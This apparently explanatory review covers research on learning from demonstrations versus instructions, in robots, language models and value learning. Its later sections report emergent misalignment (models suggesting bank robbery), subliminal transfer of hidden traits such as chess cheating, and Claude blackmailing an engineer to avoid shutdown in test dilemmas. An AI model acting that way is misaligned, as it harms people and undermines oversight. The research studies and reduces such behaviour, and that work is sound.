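*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a leading instruction-following robot model from the company Physical Intelligence. The model starts from Gemma 3, a Google model with 4 billion adjustable numbers, and adds a smaller network that produces movements. Its input includes images from up to four cameras, the robot's joint positions and the instruction. It predicts the next 50 movements, which cover one second on most of the company's robots. The robot carries out 15 or 25 of them before switching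 to a newer prediction.

The second stage is behavioural cloning with an added instruction, c, so the network learns π(a | o, c) instead of π(a | o). Without c, a picture of a kitchen would not determine what to do, because people in the recordings sometimes opened the fridge and sometimes wiped the counter.

### Which task, and how to move

The robot gets its task from the instruction and most of the information about how to do it from the recordings. As Ai and colleagues point out, "open the fridge door" doesn't specify how the arm should grasp the handle.

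A robot may ignore an instruction if its training recordings always show the same behaviour in the same scene. To test this, Ai and colleagues asked π0.7 to put dishes in the trash and trash in the dish bin, the reverse of what it had seen in training. It did so much more reliably than earlier models from the same company. The recordings also showed food being moved from a fridge to a microwave, but never the other way. The model could do the reverse only when it received, along with the instruction, pictures of what the scene should look like a few seconds later. A separate network generated these pictures from the instruction and the current view.

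New movements seem harder for these models than new wording. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* reports an average progress score of 0.83 on familiar tests, 0.76 with new instructions and 0.54 with new actions. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduces a successor with better dexterity and reliability.

Once a robot has learned enough movements, words alone can teach it a new task. π0.7 could not cook a sweet potato in an air fryer when someone just asked it to, and the robot recordings it was trained on included no examples of that task. But it could load the fryer when a person talked it through the steps, such as "pick up the sweet potato" and "open the air fryer". The researchers then trained a second network to give such instructions, and the robot did about as well without the person.

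This ability depends on the variety of the earlier recordings. Removing the most varied fifth of the robot data made π0.7 much worse at short, unfamiliar tasks, while removing a random fifth did less harm.

### How much showing a new task takes

In April 2026 the robotics company Generalist introduced GEN-1, a model pretrained on more than 500,000 hours of recordings of people wearing sensors. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* followed in August. The table compares the reported success rates of GEN-1 and GEN-1.5 with those of π0.7.

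| Model | Recordings of the task itself | Success |
|---|---|---|
| GEN-1 | About 1 hour on the robot | 99% |
| GEN-1.5 | 5 minutes, or about 50 demonstrations | 83% |
| GEN-1.5 | One demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds | 59% |
| π0.7 | Some in its general training data | Often over 90% |
| π0.7 | None, or none on that type of robot | 60–80% |

The figures can't be used to rank the models, because the tasks differ. GEN-1's tasks included folding boxes and packing phones, while GEN-1.5's were short, such as opening a jar or taking money out of a wallet.

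For the 59% result, Generalist put the recording of the demonstration into GEN-1.5's 30-second input window without training the model on it. A user might include a worked example in a question to a chatbot in the same way. The 83% result took ten small rounds of training, which changed the model's internal numbers by less than 0.15%. Generalist compares such brief training to reminding the model of something it nearly knows. The few seconds of demonstration are therefore enough only because the model had already been trained so extensively.

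Generalist used demonstrations partly because many movements are hard to describe precisely. The company argues that showing exactly how to press two Lego bricks together is much easier than describing it.

A different robot also requires some new examples, though *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* reports that Google DeepMind's model needs fewer than 200. Some movements remain difficult for other reasons. eesel AI's *Gemini Robotics 2* cites DeepMind results of 89.6% for precise insertion with a two-fingered gripper and 40% for handling a ziplock bag with a humanlike hand. The blog attributes the lower result to the more complicated hand, but a floppy bag may simply be harder to handle.

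Companies that put robots to work still collect demonstrations repeatedly. According to Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), its partners record demonstrations, train a model, test it, and use the failures to decide what to record next. A garment that arrives inside out, for example, may require new demonstrations. As in DAgger, the robot's mistakes determine what people have to show it.

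### What the recordings leave out

In teleoperation, a person controls the robot from a distance, so the recording fits the robot's body exactly. But Generalist says operators tend to move more slowly and less fluidly because they cannot feel forces, have trouble seeing and must cope with delays. They also have to understand how the robot works. For example, the RAI Institute, a robotics research organisation, says a robot with a camera on its gripper has to use its hand to look at an object before picking it up.

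In hand-guiding, a person holds the robot's arm and moves it through the task. The person can feel some resistance, but the arm's sensors may not distinguish the person's push from the object's force. The person's body can also block the camera, and guiding two arms or many fingers at once is awkward.

Instrumented gloves let people demonstrate a skill with their own hands. The gloves can record how the fingers bend and, if they have pressure sensors, how hard the fingers press, but they miss much of what the skin feels, such as an object starting to slip. A robot with a different hand also cannot copy the finger positions directly. Generalist avoids this problem in some of its recordings by having people work with a pair of handheld grippers. The grippers make the person's grasp more like the robot's, but the person can no longer do most of what fingers can do.

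First-person video is cheaper still. It shows what the hands did but not how hard they pressed or what they felt, and a head-mounted camera shows where the head is facing but not exactly where the eyes are looking. Video filmed by someone else also lacks the viewpoint of the person doing the task. Even so, Runway's Praxis-1 learns mainly from third-person video rather than teleoperation, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Runway présente Praxis-1, un modèle du monde et d'action pour la robotique* (2026).

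Generalist's results suggest how well recordings of people can transfer to robots. Neither GEN-1 nor its predecessor, GEN-0, used robot data in pretraining. The first column below shows results for a version of GEN-0 that learned each task without pretraining.

| Task | GEN-0, no pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing a robot vacuum | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
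| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

The first two columns are the best evidence of transfer because they compare the same kind of model with and without the recordings of people. Average success rose from 19% to 64%. The further rise to 99% had several causes, including more data, better algorithms and practice on the robot. The recordings came from wearable devices that measured people's hands, so ordinary video might help less. The robot still needed its own data for each task.

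Differences between bodies may matter less when a model can adapt the method. Ai and colleagues had recorded people folding laundry with small robot arms, and these people often tilted the arms to press the cloth against the table. On a larger, heavier robot, for which there were no laundry recordings, π0.7 gripped the cloth from straight above, which suited the longer arms better. It folded shirts successfully 80% of the time, compared with 80.6% for ten expert operators who had also never folded a shirt with that robot. Because π0.7 reached the same result with a different grip, its behavior was closer to what researchers call emulation in human learners than to imitation.

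### Describing an unfamiliar object

A robot can fail even to find the right object from a description. The RAI Institute asked 16 people to describe unfamiliar objects for models that search images for a described object. The models failed to find the object from the first description in 80% of cases, and still failed after five attempts in 43%.

The institute's alternative begins with a video of a person sorting the objects. Software identifies each object the person picks up, tracks it through the video and draws a box around it in each frame. These labelled frames train a small detector. For a 15-second video, the whole process takes less than ten minutes. On standard measures, the new detector did 66% better than one of the word-based models and 150% better than another.

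This is good evidence that showing a robot a strange object is more practical than describing it, but weaker evidence about the limits of words. The institute did not report whether another person could have picked out the objects from the same descriptions, and it attributes the failures to how few such objects appear in large models' training data. The comparison also favoured the demonstration, which was used to train a new detector, while the word-based models were used without further training. The experiment tested only object recognition, not whether words can describe how to handle the objects.

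### Turning a demonstration into text

Descriptions did much better in a study where software wrote them. *StellaVLA* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave a robot model one earlier demonstration of each task as a guide. Another AI model divided the recording into steps and described the purpose of each, such as reaching for the handle of a blue mug. A program then calculated how far the robot's hand had moved in each step and added that to the description. A typical line might give the movement as 0.05 in one direction, −0.02 in another and 0.10 in the third, followed by an instruction to close the gripper.

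The researchers then tested the same trained model with the text alone, the demonstration images alone, or both. The tasks were simulated, and the harder version changed conditions such as the camera angle and lighting.

| Guide | Standard tasks | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Text and images | 98.8% | 85.1% |
| Text only | 98.8% | 84.4% |
| Images only | 92.9% | 75.7% |

The model had trained with both text and images, so removing the text may itself have hurt its performance. When Xu and colleagues trained a separate model on each kind of guide, the one using images did slightly better than the one using text on the standard tasks (98.4% against 97.3%) but worse under changed conditions (78.7% against 85.0%). This is probably because the image model had learned to match the pictures to the current scene, which works only when the two look alike.

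The study shows that words and numbers can convey spatial detail once a machine has measured it, but not that people could have supplied the same text. Someone who has just picked up a mug can say that they reached for the handle, but not how many centimetres their hand moved along each of three axes. The program could include these distances in its description only because the robot had recorded its position throughout the demonstration.

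It is unclear how much the measurements contributed. Removing the three-dimensional movements lowered success on the standard tasks to 97.8%, and removing the hand's path across the image lowered it to 97.3%. The two measurements overlap, so either could partly make up for the loss of the other. The researchers did not remove the list of steps, which a person could have written and which may have been the most useful part. When the objects were in new places, the whole system did only 0.1 percentage points better than a similar model with no demonstration to guide it, probably because the old measurements no longer fitted the scene.

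Xu and colleagues also converted demonstrations by human hands into the same kind of text. Switching between human and robot demonstrations barely changed the model's next movement. But removing the demonstration changed it only slightly more, and the test did not track how these small differences affected a whole task. On a real robot arm, the model succeeded in 85% of trials on familiar tasks after training on 125 teleoperated recordings. It failed every trial of an unfamiliar task, putting blocks in a different drawer, even with a demonstration.

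### Building toy trucks

Words and demonstrations suit different parts of a task, so a robot can learn from both. *Learning to Assemble Novel Structures with Unfamiliar Parts under Semantic Constraints* (Park, Lascarides and Ramamoorthy, 2026) describes a simulated learner that had to build toy trucks from parts it had never encountered. Demonstrations taught it the parts' shapes and the exact positions in which they joined, while language taught it their names and which combinations were allowed.

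Some parts fitted together but broke a rule, such as one that the coloured parts of a dump truck must not be yellow. A teacher can state this rule clearly in one sentence, but if the teacher only swaps a yellow part for a red one, the learner might wrongly conclude that the part has to be red or that the rule covers every kind of truck.

The researchers compared several versions of the learner over 30 series of 40 building tasks. One learned only the names of parts from language. Another also stored specific corrections of the form "use this instead of this". A third, which was given the general rule whenever it broke one, made the fewest errors. It was no better than the other two at recognising parts, so the advantage came from choosing the right ones. The specific corrections gave no reliable benefit. A version that did not share the teacher's names for parts did much worse than all three.

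The result probably understates what a learner could get from corrections, because the program stored each one in its narrowest form without generalising. The simulation also removed most of the practical difficulties by supplying the outline and position of every object, carrying out the movements perfectly and keeping the conversation to a fixed pattern.

### Practice and simulation

A robot can improve on its demonstrations through practice. Generalist's GEN-1 model folds a box in about 12 seconds, compared with about 34 for earlier models, and the company reports that it can work faster than the people who demonstrated the task. Generalist attributes this speed partly to learning from experience, and also to changes in how the model runs and pretraining on data from people moving at normal speed.

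One robot's practice can also reduce how much people need to demonstrate to later robots. Ai and colleagues trained π0.7 partly on recordings from earlier models, including some that had improved by trial and error at making espresso, building boxes and folding laundry. π0.7 matched those specialised models and was faster at two of the tasks. It did worse when trained without those recordings.

Recordings of practice include many failures, and a model that copied every recording equally would learn the failures too. People therefore labelled π0.7's training data with a quality score from 1 to 5 and marked where mistakes occurred. When the robot performs a task, its instructions specify quality 5 and no mistakes. In a laundry experiment, adding lower-quality recordings improved the model if they had these labels, but could make it worse if they did not. The labels supplied information missing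 from the movements alone about which performances were worth copying.

Practice is unlikely to replace demonstrations entirely. A robot that moves at random will almost never fold a shirt, so it would have few successes to learn from. Someone also has to define success. Generalist notes that this definition differs between users and includes what the robot should not do, which is easy to overlook when the robot's improvised solutions are useful.

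Simulation can remove the need for a person to demonstrate in the real world. For some tasks, Generalist recorded a demonstration entirely in a simulator and gave it to GEN-1.5 as a guide, and a real robot then performed the task, even though the model's pretraining had included no simulated data. The simulated demonstration can come from a person, a program that has learned by trial and error, or a script. With a script, a programmer describes the movement in code, and the simulator turns that description into a demonstration the robot can copy.

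## What do language models learn from examples that instructions do not give them?

Language models can learn traits from examples that never mention those traits, including traits nobody meant to teach. Good behaviour seems to generalise better when models are taught principles and reasons than when they only see examples of good actions, though the best evidence for this comes from training that combined the two.

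Language models work with text, so even their demonstrations consist of words. A demonstration is an instance of a behaviour, such as old emails that show a person's style, while a description is a statement about it, such as "keep it short and don't apologise". Engineers can put either in the prompt, which leaves the model unchanged, or use it for fine-tuning, which changes the model's internal numbers.

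### Learning a style from four emails

Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, compared people's writing samples with their written instructions. Sixteen people, many of them PhD students used to prompting language models, each chose four email-writing tasks they might face, such as asking an adviser for feedback. For two of these tasks, each person wrote two sample emails and could edit drafts from OpenAI's GPT-4 to do so. Each person also wrote and revised instructions telling GPT-4 how to write. The participants then compared emails that different systems had produced for the other two tasks, without knowing which system had written each one.

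| What the system had | Model | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| The task only | GPT-4 | 27.3% |
| The person's instructions | GPT-4 | 46.9% |
| Four sample emails in the prompt | GPT-4 | 51.6% |
| Four sample emails, ordinary fine-tuning | Mistral 7B | 55.5% |
| Four sample emails, DITTO | Mistral 7B | 68.8% |

DITTO is the researchers' own method. It begins with brief fine-tuning on the samples, after which the model writes its own versions of the same emails. Training then treats the person's emails as better than anything the model writes, and the model's later attempts as better than its earlier ones:

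person's emails > latest attempts > ... > first attempts.

Four emails can yield many comparisons this way. The comparisons also show what the person would not write, which the samples alone do not. For instance, GPT-4's emails used stock phrases such as "hope this message finds you well" more often than DITTO's did. As in DAgger, the corrections depend on the learner's own mistakes, but nobody has to consult the expert again.

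Shaikh and colleagues conclude that people struggle to put their preferences into a prompt. The table supports this only weakly, because with the same model, sample emails beat written instructions by less than five percentage points, and most of DITTO's advantage came from the training method. Nobody fine-tuned a model on the written instructions for comparison.

*Tuning-Free Personalized Alignment via Trial-Error-Explain In-Context Learning* (Cho, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer method that combines samples with descriptions. A model tries to imitate fewer than ten samples of a person's writing, and the method adds each failed attempt to the prompt with an explanation of what was wrong. With another language model as the judge, this won up to 91.5% of comparisons with the previous best method. Some of a person's style can evidently be put into words, though it may take a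 model with samples to find those words.

### A preference hidden in numbers

An email plainly contains its writer's style. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that examples can also pass on a trait to which they have no visible connection, an effect they called *subliminal learning*. Their best-known experiment has five steps:

1. An engineer instructs a model, the "teacher", to love owls.
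2. The teacher continues lists of numbers such as 378, 232, 489.
3. A program discards any answer that contains anything except numbers.
4. The engineer fine-tunes a fresh copy of the original model, the "student", on the remaining lists. The student never receives the instruction about owls.
5. When someone asks the student for its favourite animal, it names owls much more often than before.

Cloud and colleagues found that the preference passed between copies of the same starting model but not, for example, from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to Alibaba's Qwen model. A person reading the lists would also learn nothing about owls.

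The teacher acquired the preference from an instruction, so the preference is easy to put into words, even though the number lists that convey it contain no explicit mention of it.

Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, looked for traits that instructions could not easily produce. They trained a teacher model to count how often a letter appears in a list of words, then had it answer 11,000 unrelated requests. They removed anything about counting letters or spelling and fine-tuned a student model on the rest. In their most successful version, the student's counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 59.8%. With the best instruction they tried, which told the model to go through the text one character at a time and keep a running total, accuracy was only 29.8%.

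That instruction describes letter counting adequately. But the model had to answer without writing out any steps, so it may have been unable to follow the instruction even if it knew what to do. When the researchers put worked examples of counting in the prompt, the examples did no better than instructions and lowered accuracy. Fine-tuning mattered more in this case than the choice between examples and instructions.

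The student also had to resemble the teacher to learn from its answers, much as a person has to know the words in a short instruction to benefit from it. When the researchers trained a model from a different family on the same kind of answers, it scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for a comparison model whose teacher had no training in counting. The model from the different family was able to learn the skill, since it reached 80.9% when trained directly on counting problems.

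In another of their experiments, a teacher replied in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. Students trained on its number lists replied in French for 23.5% of female names and never for male ones. In a third, students of a teacher that cheated at chess cheated in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Training gave these students both the numbers and the probabilities the teacher had assigned to other possible numbers. Without those probabilities, students needed 50 times as much data to pick up the French habit, and the rate reached 17.0% at best.

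### How numbers can carry a preference

Cloud and colleagues gave a mathematical reason why the starting model matters. In a simplified version, the teacher's internal numbers differ from the student's by a small amount Δ. On any given input, this changes the teacher's output by about JΔ, where the matrix J records how strongly each output responds to each internal number. A training step that pulls the student's output towards the teacher's changes the student's internal numbers by

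δ = ηJᵀJΔ,

where η is the size of the step. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

Δ · δ = η|JΔ|²,

which cannot be negative. The step never takes the student in the opposite direction from the teacher, even if the input has nothing to do with owls. If the student starts from different internal numbers, there is no such guarantee.

This explains how a student can drift towards a teacher that has had extra training, but the owl-loving teacher had only been given an instruction, and its internal numbers were the same as the student's. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose that the instruction acts like a *steering vector*, a fixed set of numbers added to the model's internal activity as it processes text. They estimated the vector by subtracting the model's average activity without the instruction from its average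 activity with it. Adding the vector to the original model made it favour the animal without any instruction.

Fine-tuning on the teacher's numbers shifted the student's activity in nearly the same direction, and undoing that shift removed more than half of the student's preference. When the researchers cancelled the vector in the teacher while it was writing its lists, the students acquired almost none of the preference for the animal. The vector evidently affects both which animals a model favours and which numbers it generates, and its effect on the numbers is specific to that model.

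*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites earlier work that found transfer depends on the rare positions in the lists where teachers with different traits would write different things. Hiding those positions from the student mostly prevents transfer. This fits the steering-vector account, which describes what the student learns, and adds where in the lists the student learns it. But a single vector doesn't account for everything. The best one that Dubiński and colleagues could find for letter counting reached 48.8% accuracy. It got every answer wrong when the count was above ten, while their student still got 11.1% of those right.

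Later work found that transfer is possible without a shared starting model, but usually tiny. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained thousands of small students under varied settings. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference for the animal than any comparison student, and the median increase among those students was 35.3 percentage points. When the two models had different starting numbers and had read their training text in a different order, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points.

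Artificial lists that copied only how often the teacher used each number kept 40–92% of the effect in one family of models and 5–36% in another. So part of the hidden signal can be as simple as number frequencies, although no human reader could tell from those frequencies that they meant owls.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect is fragile. They found it when they used LoRA, a common shortcut that trains a small addition to a network, but it disappeared when they trained the whole network. It also depended on context. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the prompt opened with the same standard sentences as in training, but in 12.9% when it did not. Tang and colleagues got transfer when they trained a whole network, so "artifact" is probably too strong, but their model was much smaller.

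### Bad car advice and bank robbery

Examples can also teach more than their subject matter suggests. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for computer code, each answered with code that had security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, which the researchers called *emergent misalignment*.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same result by training models on incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance and five other subjects. When a user asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Training on correct advice about the same subjects had no such effect. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that experts in a preregistered survey failed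 to predict emergent misalignment.

A likely reason is that the examples do not show which habit produced them. Someone who gives wrong advice about brakes may be ignorant about cars or may wish people harm. Either would explain the examples, just as someone who points at two nuts and says "two" could be naming the number or that particular pair. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* finds that models can learn the narrow habit, but the general one is more stable and efficient.

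Wang and colleagues looked for the general habit inside GPT-4o. They used a second network to break the model's internal activity into 2.1 million features, and checked which had become more active after training on bad advice. One of these normally responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. They suggest that the model had learned many kinds of character from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthened the characters most likely to give it, which also brought out their other behaviour. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, traced similar features in four other models to web pages with stories about villains and domination.

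If the model already contains the characters, training can select one with very little information. In another experiment by Wang and colleagues, the model received only a score for each answer, with higher scores for bad advice, and still became broadly misaligned. Misalignment was also easy to reverse. In a model trained on insecure code, 120 examples of secure code cut it to 0.1%, and 120 correct health answers cut it to 0.5%. Similarly, Miton and DeDeo's simulated riding pupils could acquire 30 features from four corrections because most of the pattern came from the learner.

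Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute that the fine-tuned model takes on an evil character. They compared the original model's internal activity on a test question with its activity on the fine-tuning examples. The more similar the activity, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. Models that were only told to play an evil character showed no such pattern. Rewriting the examples in another format, such as presenting medical advice as computer code, cut misalignment by an average of 52.5%.

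These results are good evidence that the change is patchier than a complete switch of character. But distance from the training examples only predicts where the bad behaviour will appear. It doesn't explain why training on bad car advice leads to crime and not just to more mistakes. A villainous character that comes out mainly in situations like the training examples would fit both sets of findings.

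A few words of context can change what a model learns from examples. When Betley and colleagues changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, training on the same kind of code did not make the model malicious, because the stated purpose ruled out malice as the reason for writing it.

### Can a model say what it has learned?

In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of risky economic choices or insecure code, without any description of either habit. The models could still describe these tendencies, for instance by calling themselves risk-seeking or their code insecure. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports that misaligned models rate themselves as more harmful, and that the ratings move back after corrective training.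 The shifts were clearer in models trained on trivia questions than in those trained on code.

Models' reports about their own habits are less reliable when the habit depends on a trigger, according to *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026). For example, a model might answer in French only after a female name. This is a serious limitation of trying to find hidden habits by asking models about them.

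A model's report about itself can also be accurate without coming from self-knowledge. *Looking Inward* (2024) found that models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models trained on the same data, and that their predictions changed when their behaviour changed. But *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) argues that models' self-descriptions are mostly generic. On one of its tests, a model's self-descriptions became more accurate after fine-tuning, but so did a prediction based only on the average behaviour of a group of models. The fine-tuning had made the model more typical, so a generic description fit it better. If training has strengthened a villainous character in a misaligned model, the model may call itself harmful just because such a character would say that.

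Models and human experts were asked very different questions about what they had learned, so the results don't show that models explain themselves better. Surgeons left out more than half of what they knew in some studies, but they had to list steps and decisions. The models mostly had to name a general tendency, and a surgeon could presumably say "I'm cautious" without difficulty. A fairer comparison would have a model write instructions for its new skill and test whether another model could use them, as researchers did with people who had learned an artificial grammar. Dubiński and colleagues wrote the letter-counting instructions themselves, so their experiment does not show whether the trained model could have written better ones.

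### Adding the reasons

If examples don't determine which underlying habit a model learns, stating the reasons for an action should help. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. Earlier versions of Claude, the company's model, had behaved badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, the model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair, and it sometimes blackmails the engineer. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. A token is a word or part of a word.

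| Further training | Amount (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more data | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

In every example used for the second row, the model declined to do anything wrong in a situation much like the test, but these examples helped far less than ones in which the model also explained its choice. An explanation shows whether the model objected to the blackmail, the risk of being caught or something about that particular email, which a refusal alone doesn't show.

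The researchers got the better answers by adding an instruction to the prompt, such as one to be open and to respect established rules. They deleted it before training, so the model learned the behaviour from the examples without seeing the instruction.

Training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations. The model trained on advice did best in those audits overall, although a user faced the dilemma in its training examples and the model only had to reply thoughtfully.

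The advice also consisted of examples, so this result doesn't clearly favor description. The examples showed a model giving good advice and stating its reasons. Their quality mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each answer, as the last step in preparing them, to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that step, the model misbehaved 19% of the time, even though it was still learning from advice about dilemmas.

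Documents about the constitution come closer to pure description. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on a large set of them and on fictional stories about AIs behaving admirably, and its rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. Few if any of these texts showed the model what to do in the test, since the stories were not about blackmail or similar temptations. But a story is also a kind of demonstration, in which a narrator can explain the character's reasons, so the documents about the constitution do not account for the whole drop. Adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents cut misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3.

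Models also learned the constitution's content better from documents than from the same material rewritten as questions and answers. The researchers suspect this is because models acquire most of their facts from documents, and may treat a chat full of unfamiliar claims as a sign that the assistant makes things up. Even after training on documents, a model could learn the description of Claude without fully adopting it, giving one answer when asked what Claude believes and another when asked what it believes itself.

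Kutasov and colleagues conclude that combining principles with demonstrations works best, and the improvements from the documents survived later training by trial and error. But most of the experiments used older, mid-sized or small Claude models, and Anthropic designed both the training and the tests. The researchers also write that they don't fully understand why some of their methods work, which makes the effects in new settings hard to predict. Examples of good behaviour in dilemmas improved the model's conduct mainly in similar dilemmas, while examples of bad car advice led a model to recommend crimes.

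## Can human values be shown where they cannot be stated?

People's conduct can show a good deal about what they value, but only to an observer who already assumes something about how people go wrong. It also reveals little about things they would never do. Even so, many researchers in AI alignment want machines to learn human values from behaviour, because writing the values down is difficult too. The argument has three steps:

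1. People cannot write down everything they care about.
2. Their conduct reflects what they care about.
3. So a machine that is supposed to serve them should learn what they care about from their conduct.

*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) illustrates the first step with a hypothetical traveller who asks an AI agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets one with an extremely long layover. The traveller could have ruled this out in a sentence, but a cheap ticket can be bad in many ways, and hardly anyone would think of them all in advance. The argument therefore depends only on people leaving things out, not on their values being impossible to put into words.

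### A machine that is unsure what people want

The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes the best-known version of the argument in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. He proposes that a machine's only aim should be to satisfy human preferences, that it should start out uncertain what they are, and that human behaviour should be its ultimate source of information about them.

The uncertainty is meant to keep the machine under control. A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to stop people switching it off, since it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. Suppose instead that a robot thinks its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Going ahead without asking is worth

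0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

on average. If the owner knows which it is and will switch the robot off when the plan is bad, waiting for the owner's decision is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. But an owner who decided at random would bring this down to 1, and the robot would do better to ignore the switch. Even here, the machine needs some idea of how often people make mistakes.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turns the proposal into a game for a person and a robot. Both are rewarded according to the person's reward function, but only the person knows what it is. This avoids two problems with ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. First, a robot that watched someone make coffee and adopted that person's reward function would try to get coffee for itself. Second, the ordinary method assumes that people act as if no robot were there, although someone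 who wants a robot's help has a reason to teach it.

In one of their examples, a paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. She makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she very slightly prefers staples. If she thinks only of her own two items, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that expects this behaviour learns only that θ is below 0.5. It takes the average of the remaining possibilities, 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

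Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested the idea in simulation, with 500 different reward functions for a robot moving around a grid. Demonstrations designed to teach worked better than expert demonstrations on every measure. In one case, the expert went straight to the best area and stayed there, while the teacher visited both good areas. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a cooking game in which the person sometimes waits, because picking up an ingredient might suggest the wrong recipe.

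These demonstrators were programs, but people also adapt their actions when they know they are demonstrating a task. The basic game assumes that the person knows her own reward function. Its best strategies also require the two players to coordinate perfectly in advance, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept is unrealistic. Most of what a machine could observe people doing, such as shopping or driving, is not meant as a lesson.

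### Separating wants from mistakes

The second step of the argument runs into trouble because conduct depends on people's mistakes as well as their wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns wants into actions, well or badly. Together they produce the person's behaviour, π = p(R). An observer sees only π, and very different pairs can produce it:

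wants to win money, and picks the best action for that → calls the bet

wants to lose money, and picks the worst action for that → calls the bet

In general, reversing both a person's wants and the planner that turns those wants into actions leaves the behaviour unchanged. More observation does not help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

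A less peculiar example is a poker player, Alice, who holds a full house. Only four tens would beat her, and Bob is unlikely to have them, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out the odds. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and think his confidence means he has four tens. It would help to see what she does when she knows Bob's cards, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that anyone who infers her motives from this is already making assumptions about people.

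When two explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Reversing both the wants and the planner adds only a few symbols to the program, so the reversed explanation is about as simple as the original.

Some useless explanations are probably simpler than the true one. "She wants to do exactly what she does" requires little more than a description of her behaviour, and no explanation that reproduces the behaviour can be much shorter. An explanation most people would accept must also specify her errors and their size, such as how strongly an irrelevant number affects what she will pay for chocolate. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that this extra information is necessary, citing evidence that people disagree about what is rational, both between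 and within cultures. But even if the conjecture is wrong, simplicity cannot rule out the reversed explanation.

An observer who assumes that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want can still dismiss the idea that Alice is trying to lose money and failing. The result shows only that the observer cannot learn this assumption from behaviour alone. People evidently share many such assumptions, since they often agree about who is being irrational. The assumption about doing better than chance takes a single sentence to state, so a few words can make a demonstration much more informative.

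In other cases, knowing that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want isn't enough to tell what they want. A man who smokes every day and says he wants to stop may be failing to do what he wants, or he may want to smoke and be telling people what they like to hear.

### Assuming a bias, or testing for one

One reply is to assume what kind of mistake people make and estimate its size from their behaviour. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, do this for drivers that pay more attention to some objects than others. The drivers were trained programs in traffic situations recorded on real roads. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, do the same for fading memory in a navigation task. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), earlier work found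 that modelling people's systematic mistakes can give better estimates of their rewards than assuming people are perfectly rational.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the standard models of the demonstrator are wrong in most applications, and that researchers try to improve them either by adding details by hand or by learning the model from data. Learning the model can't rely on behaviour alone, for the reason Armstrong and Mindermann give, but it could work if the observer already knew what people wanted in enough cases.

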